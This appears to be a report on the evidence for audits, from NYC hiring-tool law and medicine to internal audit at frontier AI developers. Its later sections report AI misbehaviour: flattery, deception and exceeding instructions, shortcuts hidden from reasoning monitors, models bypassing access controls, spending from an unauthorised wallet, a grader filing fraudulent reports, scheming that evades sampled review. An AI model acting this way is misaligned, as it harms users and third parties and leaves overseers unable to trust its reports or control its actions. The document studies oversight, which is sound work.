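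For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the audit reports and notices to applicants required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and notices from 13. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces human discretion or substantially assists it, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Applicants can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing has no such tool, thinks its recruiters have enough discretion to fall outside the law, or is ignoring it.

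The number of published audits grew slowly. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 in the law's first six months, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, could find 116 by early November 2024. Those 116 audits may not be typical. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, so the published audits could make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

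The city was supposed to catch employers that broke the rules. DiNapoli's office reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while DiNapoli's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When DiNapoli's staff made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right department.

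The 17 problems are only potential violations, but a few borderline cases can't explain the gap between one and 17, and the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. According to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Reviewing published audits can't solve this problem, because the employers most likely to be breaking the law haven't published any.

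The incentives were also weak. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a violation that lasts a year. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is about $5,500, which may be less than the price of an audit. The law also doesn't require an employer to act on a disparity the audit reveals, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

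Local Law 144 provides direct evidence about algorithms, but more about the effect of requiring audits than about the effect of auditing itself. Nobody has shown whether the audits changed who gets hired in New York, and low compliance would make any effect hard to detect. If the law led 5% of employers to carry out an audit, and each audit narrowed the gap in selection rates by five percentage points, the average gap across all employers would shrink by a quarter of a point. The law's record gives reason to doubt that requiring audits and publishing the results will be enough, though it isn't evidence that audits fail.

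### Audit and feedback in medicine

Medicine has the largest body of randomised evidence on whether telling people about their performance improves it. In audit and feedback, somebody measures how often clinicians follow a recommended practice and reports the result to them. The latest Cochrane review, by Noah Ivers and colleagues (2025), covers 292 studies. On average, audit and feedback increased the share of cases in which clinicians followed the recommended practice by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If doctors had been ordering a recommended test for 50% of eligible patients, that would rise to about 56%.

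Results varied widely around the average. The median improvement was only 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the comparisons showed no improvement or a slight decline. Clinicians who started from a low level improved more. Feedback also tended to work better when it covered a clinician's own results instead of the team's, and when it compared them with those of the best performers. Those last two patterns come from comparing different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain them.

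One reason to expect a smaller effect from algorithmic audits is that a doctor can act on feedback with the next patient, while the team behind the ranking tool may need new data, several months and a manager's permission. But a finding that does lead to a software fix could achieve more, because the fix applies to every later application, whereas a doctor has to remember the advice each time. Researchers can't use the Cochrane figure to predict the effect of an algorithmic audit, but it is a useful warning about study size, since they would need nearly 1,100 systems in each group to detect an improvement from 50% to 56%.

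### Internal audit functions and self-policing

Evidence on companies that check themselves is mostly observational. Matthew Ege, an accounting researcher, reported in 2015 that American companies with higher-quality internal audit functions were less likely to have management misconduct. The association remained after Ege accounted for the quality of the board, its audit committee and the external auditor.

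This is some support for the third line, but a company with honest managers may also be more willing to pay for good auditors. Ege's study is also about misconduct by senior managers, such as misleading accounts. A biased ranking tool usually involves no misconduct, and an audit team that is good at catching fraud may not have anyone who can test a model. The finding is most relevant to whether managers are hiding or overriding bad results.

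In a 2011 paper, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied factories that joined the EPA's self-audit programme, under which companies disclose their own violations in return for lower fines. They found that factories which disclosed violations and promised to police themselves later improved both their legal compliance and environmental performance. The regulator also inspected these factories less, which appears to have been justified.

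Their 2010 study of factories covered by the Clean Air Act is more useful for deciding when to trust such a promise. Companies were more likely to keep it if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they hadn't been explicitly threatened with punishment when they made it. Those with a poor record were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

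The factories chose to join, so some of the improvement may reflect the kind of company that volunteers. Short and Toffel's results also come from an industry where inspectors already visited and took measurements. Most developers of algorithms face no similar inspections, so the findings support internal audits mainly where a regulator can check the same systems. They also give little reason to hope that voluntary audits will reform the worst companies.

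### The Indian experiment on who pays

Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised experiment there and published the results in 2013. In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit.

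The researchers randomly chose half of the 473 plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other staff checked some of the auditors' measurements by repeating them, and in the second year the auditors also earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

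This is the best evidence in any field that better auditing changes what companies do as well as what auditors write. The researchers changed how plants got their auditors, who paid those auditors, how they earned bonuses and whether anyone checked their work, so the effect of payment can't be isolated. Repeated measurements alone might have produced much of the improvement.

Increasing the number of ordinary audits had less effect. In a second experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, Duflo and her colleagues had the regulator inspect a randomly chosen set of plants more often. Those plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but their average emissions did not fall significantly. The regulator was no more likely to identify the most extreme polluters or to impose costly penalties.

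The first experiment applies fairly well to New York City's bias audits, because employers there also choose and pay the auditor. The city could assign auditors at random and have a second team recalculate a sample of the impact ratios. The experiment applies less well to audits by employees, because the company has to pay their salaries, though a board could still have outsiders repeat some of the tests. Auditors in Gujarat also had a legal limit and an instrument to measure against it, whereas auditors of a ranking tool first have to choose a fairness measure.

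### Design features with support in several fields

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in finance, food, transport, health care and environmental protection, and reviews research on five features of audit design. It covers audits by outsiders, but a company could adapt most of these features for its own audits. The right-hand column applies the features to the ranking tool.

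| Feature | Finding from another field | Possible use in an audit of the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections | Use applicants' complaints to decide what to audit first |
| Independence | In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with those they had audited before | Change the lead auditor from time to time |
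| Access | Patients found 205 English hospitals cleaner during inspection periods | Test the live tool without warning the product team |
| Training and standards | Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the rules | Have two auditors judge the same results separately |
| Action afterwards | Publishing food inspection results improved compliance in one study but not in others | Report which faults passed a retest |

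A randomised trial found that training and peer review made food inspectors more accurate and consistent, but the evidence on rotating auditors is mixed. A new auditor takes a fresh look but needs months to learn how the company's data fit together. Research on licensing is also mixed, and several studies found that stricter requirements for accountants made no difference to quality.

Most of this research measures whether audits are accurate or strict, and much less measures whether anyone was better off. Raji, Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their review is selective and that the features may depend on one another, so access might help only if the auditor is independent. If so, a company that gives its auditors full access to the code but lets the product manager decide their pay could gain very little.

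American financial regulation has one way of linking disclosure to repairs. A public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and it keeps some of the deficiencies it finds confidential if the firm fixes them within 12 months. A regulator could make employers the same offer, keeping the 18% result confidential for a year and publishing it if the ranking tool then failed a retest. This would give the employer a deadline and a reason to meet it, and it might make auditors less afraid to record the number. But applicants during that year would not know about a fault that may have kept them from getting an interview.

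## How do developers of the most advanced AI models audit themselves?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, routinely test their models before release. They have published far less about whether anyone checks that they follow their own safety rules. Suppose a company has promised to test whether each new model can help someone build a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above a limit. A safety team would design and run the test, and an internal auditor would check whether the team tested the released version, whether the result arrived before the launch decision, and whether a senior manager had waived the limit.

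Anthropic gave a small example of the second kind of check in October 2024, when it updated its safety policy and listed times it had not fully complied with the old one. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability out of some tests. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed little risk. Retesting the model would not have revealed the missed deadline, because the fault was in the company's procedures.

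Gomez and colleagues found little evidence by December 2025 that checks at frontier developers covered the whole organisation or compliance with its safety framework, the document setting out how it will manage severe risks. Developers did hire outsiders to test their models for particular abilities, such as hacking, and obtained information security certificates.

### The case for an internal audit function

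Schuett argues that frontier developers need a third line, an internal audit function, because their risks are unusually hard for a board to see. A model can develop a dangerous ability that nobody predicted and no test has revealed. Once the model is in use, it is difficult to prevent harm, and similar models can spread quickly. Directors therefore depend heavily on what managers tell them. Internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture, and be a contact point for whistleblowers.

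Schuett also accepts that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise an ineffective practice. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because few people can judge whether a test for deception is sound, and many of them already work in the safety teams that the auditors would examine. Auditors also cannot simply adopt the banks' current rules, because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

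The argument relies mainly on experience in other industries. No study has compared frontier developers that have an internal audit function with those that don't, and there are so few of these companies that such a study could hardly reach a firm conclusion.

### Why conclusions about a model go out of date first

Gomez and colleagues grade the three levels of audit by how quickly the findings lose their value and how much trouble they cause:

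| Level | Example of a question | Loss of value over time | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the model refuse dangerous requests when users try to trick it? | Fast | High | High |
| System | Would the company notice and stop a user who succeeded? | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can halt a release, and has anyone overruled them? | Slow | Low | Low |

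Audit conclusions about a model go out of date fastest, because attackers keep inventing jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and developers keep replacing the model. Conclusions about access controls and event logs last longer because these usually change only when someone in the company decides to change them. The authority to approve a launch changes even less often.

Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release about every 110 days. At that rate, an audit done on a model's release day and repeated a year later would describe the latest model for only 110 of the 365 days, or about 30% of the time. Developers can release models faster than that. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, added two more GPT-6 models the same month, and planned another for October.

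The grades in the table are judgements, because nobody has measured how fast these conclusions go out of date. The high rate for models is convincing, but governance may change faster at a frontier developer than at an ordinary company. Anthropic, for example, doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and a team formed a few months after an audit may not know about a procedure the auditors approved.

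A finding can also stay valid for a long time without being very useful. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and policies for handling incidents when hackers broke into its systems in 2017, but it had left a known flaw unrepaired. An audit of governance alone could have missed this flaw. An audit of the model alone can't show whether a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Gomez and colleagues expect that combining audits at all three levels would give the most durable assurance, at the highest total cost.

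### Staff, timing and access

Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Auditors recruited from the company's safety teams may have to examine controls they helped to design, so they should first spend a cooling-off period auditing something else. A young company can also change its arrangements as it grows. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

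The IIA requires auditors to reassess an organisation's risks at least once a year and recommends a review every quarter. The risks from AI can change substantially even within a quarter. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals using its model for cyberattacks were still closely directing the work. By November it had found a state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out 80–90% of a campaign. An audit plan approved in August could easily have ranked the risk of such highly automated attacks too low.

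Annual audits suit governance and stable systems. For an unexpected problem, Gomez and colleagues suggest a rapid review lasting six to eight weeks, but this would take up 38% to 51% of a 110-day gap between releases. Automated checks can run continuously, so they are attractive for access logs and monitoring systems, but the checks themselves also need to be audited.

Auditors need four kinds of information:

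- Structural information, such as board minutes and organisation charts, shows who is supposed to be in charge.
- Procedural information shows how a control is supposed to work.
- Operational information, including interviews and incident records, shows whether staff use the control.
- Technical information, including test results, logs and sometimes the weights themselves, shows what the model and its safeguards do.

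With only the first two, auditors can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works. The fourth is the most dangerous to share, because someone who stole the weights could use the model without its safeguards. A company can reduce the danger by giving auditors limited time in a sealed environment and recording what they open. If the company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain what they couldn't check.

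### What the EU code asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, whose safety provisions appear in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these provisions would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. In commitment 8, signatories agree to divide responsibility for severe risks in a way that closely follows the three lines model:

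| Responsibility | Who could hold it, according to the code | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A risk or audit committee of the board | The board |
| Ownership | The heads of research and product | First line |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer who does not also run research or product development | Second line |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit | Third line |

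A company that follows all four of the code's suggestions is presumed to have allocated these responsibilities properly. The head of internal audit should have the support of an internal audit function "or equivalent", plus outside assurance where appropriate. But a company may comply in other ways, and elsewhere the code includes internal audit functions only "if available". A developer without an internal audit function is therefore not necessarily in breach, but it must still arrange some form of internal assurance for its board or another independent body.

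Signatories also agree to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power. Auditors need computing power to repeat safety tests on large models. The last part of commitment 8 is about a healthy risk culture. Possible signs include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. These are only examples, so companies don't have to run or publish such surveys.

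The underlying duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The European Commission could then begin to demand information, access models or order recalls. It is too early to judge whether enforcement will make internal audits stricter.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out and how the company uses outside assessors. The law does not require an internal audit function or an independent audit. An earlier Californian bill would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

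The Californian law does make some forms of audit-washing risky. A large developer that makes a materially false statement about its compliance with its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report severe dangers, and pass these reports to their directors and officers at least every quarter. The reports give directors a source of information other than the managers in charge of a launch, which is one benefit Schuett wants from internal audit.

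New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. New York is also setting up an office within its financial regulator to oversee these developers. Like California, it lets companies decide who checks compliance internally.

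OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. It does not replace the company's older Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond the law. The two may define a catastrophic risk differently, so auditors would need to know which definition applied when the company approved a model.

The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee with the power to halt releases, a veto that internal auditors can't hold. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, found only "some limited evidence" after nearly a year that the nonprofit was trying to carry out its oversight role.

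### Two launch decisions at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the update had done well in the standard tests and users in a small trial had seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it weighed a few testers' impressions against favourable results and released the update.

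The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. People who enjoy flattery may rate it highly and may use a flattering model more, so the trial could have rewarded the same fault as the training. OpenAI promised to block future launches over such problems even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trial results were good.

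Seventeen months later, OpenAI did stop a launch. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. OpenAI had planned to put the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

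This is good evidence that a safety team's findings can stop a valuable product shortly before launch. Most of the findings shelved in earlier cases came from staff who lacked that influence. The decision may have been easier because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and could keep selling it. Jain's phrase about not quite meeting the bar also leaves open how high the bar was. One cancelled model can't show how many faulty ones have passed the same tests.

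Internal auditors would also ask what happened to the model afterwards. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. Cancelling a release does not by itself stop staff from using a model for their own work, and Gomez and colleagues point out that outside reviews mostly do not cover such internal use.

### A training penalty that Google applied by mistake

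Google found a fault in its own methods and published it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is taking a shortcut to score well without doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

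A reviewer who relied on the reasoning to catch shortcuts would miss about one in nine at the lower rate and more than one in three at the higher. A team that counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have concluded that the training had worked very well. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The figures come from a single training run, so they may not apply to other models. Even so, before auditors accept a model's reasoning as evidence, they should check the training records for any penalty or reward that could have affected that reasoning.

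### Incidents that OpenAI found months later

Testing before release also comes too late for harm that a model causes during its development. In July 2026 OpenAI's models were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI later set up a public page on unauthorised actions by its models. By mid-October the page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

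In one case, an internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader, an AI model that scores another model's work, didn't consistently treat this as a problem and marked some of the answers correct. In another case, a model under test spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that OpenAI's testers had not given it. This happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September, at least 67 days later.

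The grader's mistake matters beyond that one test. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that a scoring program that overlooks cheating rewards the model for it and makes similar cheating more likely. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's graders itself tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Auditors at a frontier developer therefore need to test the graders too, for example by giving them answers obtained by cheating and counting how many they accept.

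OpenAI says it has since strengthened its security, improved its grading, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such work. These substantial changes address the causes OpenAI identified, but the public has only the company's word that they work. An internal auditor could retest them by staging similar incidents and recording how long the monitoring takes to detect each one.

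The list can't show whether OpenAI's models misbehave more than its competitors'. Nineteen incidents could be a high or a low rate, depending on how many millions of tasks the models carried out. Penalising the company with the longest list would discourage the others from publishing one.

OpenAI's public record of its own safety incidents was incomplete. In early September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that AI agents had left on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It released the first reports under that framework less than two weeks later (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI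 discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like these. California's reporting duty mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it does not extend to damaging an abandoned wiki. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when.

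Under the EU code, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. Both periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and California's 15-day period also starts at discovery. A company that took 67 days to notice a breach could therefore still report it on time. Because these deadlines give developers little reason to look harder for incidents, their boards should also ask how long incidents went unnoticed.

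### The dispute over OpenAI's safety culture

David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in *The Atlantic*, published five days after the company confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

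Robinson objects mainly to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as the systems become more capable. He wants the kind of rigour found in nuclear power plants. OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

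Learning from use has some merit. The Mayo Clinic's monitoring found faults that no test before launch could have caught, and OpenAI's own tests missed its model's flattery, which came to light only after the public tried it. The method works when failures are small and the company can notice them quickly and undo them. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days, but it took months to notice some of the incidents from June, and it can't undo a breach of someone else's computer system.

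The evidence therefore supports Robinson's criticism more strongly on detecting failures than on launch decisions. He was well placed to see how the company prepared its launch reports, but he is one person, and a colleague on another team might describe the culture differently. The shelved model doesn't refute him, because a company can make one careful decision and still be too hurried the rest of the time.

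OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing results from the anonymous staff surveys that the EU code suggests. Like Boeing's surveys of its delegates, these would measure the problem and show whether it shrank over time. An internal audit function could run the survey and report the results directly to the board, bypassing managers whom staff might fear.

### What outside reviewers can confirm

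Developers sometimes ask outsiders to check part of their work, and what these reviewers can confirm depends on what they are shown. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method OpenAI used to find out whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to be dangerous. Gomez and colleagues describe this as a review of documents alone. METR could judge whether the planned tests were adequate and recommend improvements, but it couldn't confirm the results.

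METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on sabotage risk, the danger that a model might secretly work against the company or its users. Anthropic supplied written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist of the assumptions behind its argument. METR then judged where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. A review like this can find gaps in the reasoning and untested assumptions. But METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it and didn't inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly, so it would have had difficulty detecting an important omission.

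OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, direct access to the private reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited time and at a limited rate. Apollo could confirm what the models wrote in the cases it examined. These limits protect the company's secrets but reduce the chance of finding rare behaviour. If a model schemed in 1 of every 1,000 cases and a reviewer read 200 chosen at random, the reviewer would see no scheming 82% of the time (0.999^200). Even a much larger sample could be misleading if the model recognises a test, as the auditing games showed.

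All three reviews dealt with particular models or arguments, and none could confirm that a company follows its whole safety framework from day to day. Internal audit is meant to fill that gap. An outside reviewer could then check the internal auditors' work by repeating a sample of their tests, and would need access to much less sensitive material than for a full audit from scratch.

A regulator may eventually be able to make some of these comparisons. Signatories of the EU code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each advanced model, normally by the time it goes on sale, and unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. They must also keep detailed records of their tests for at least ten years and supply them on request. The AI Office could use these records to check whether a developer's report matches its test results. These checks would need skilled staff, and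 the experts who led the code's drafting endorsed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.
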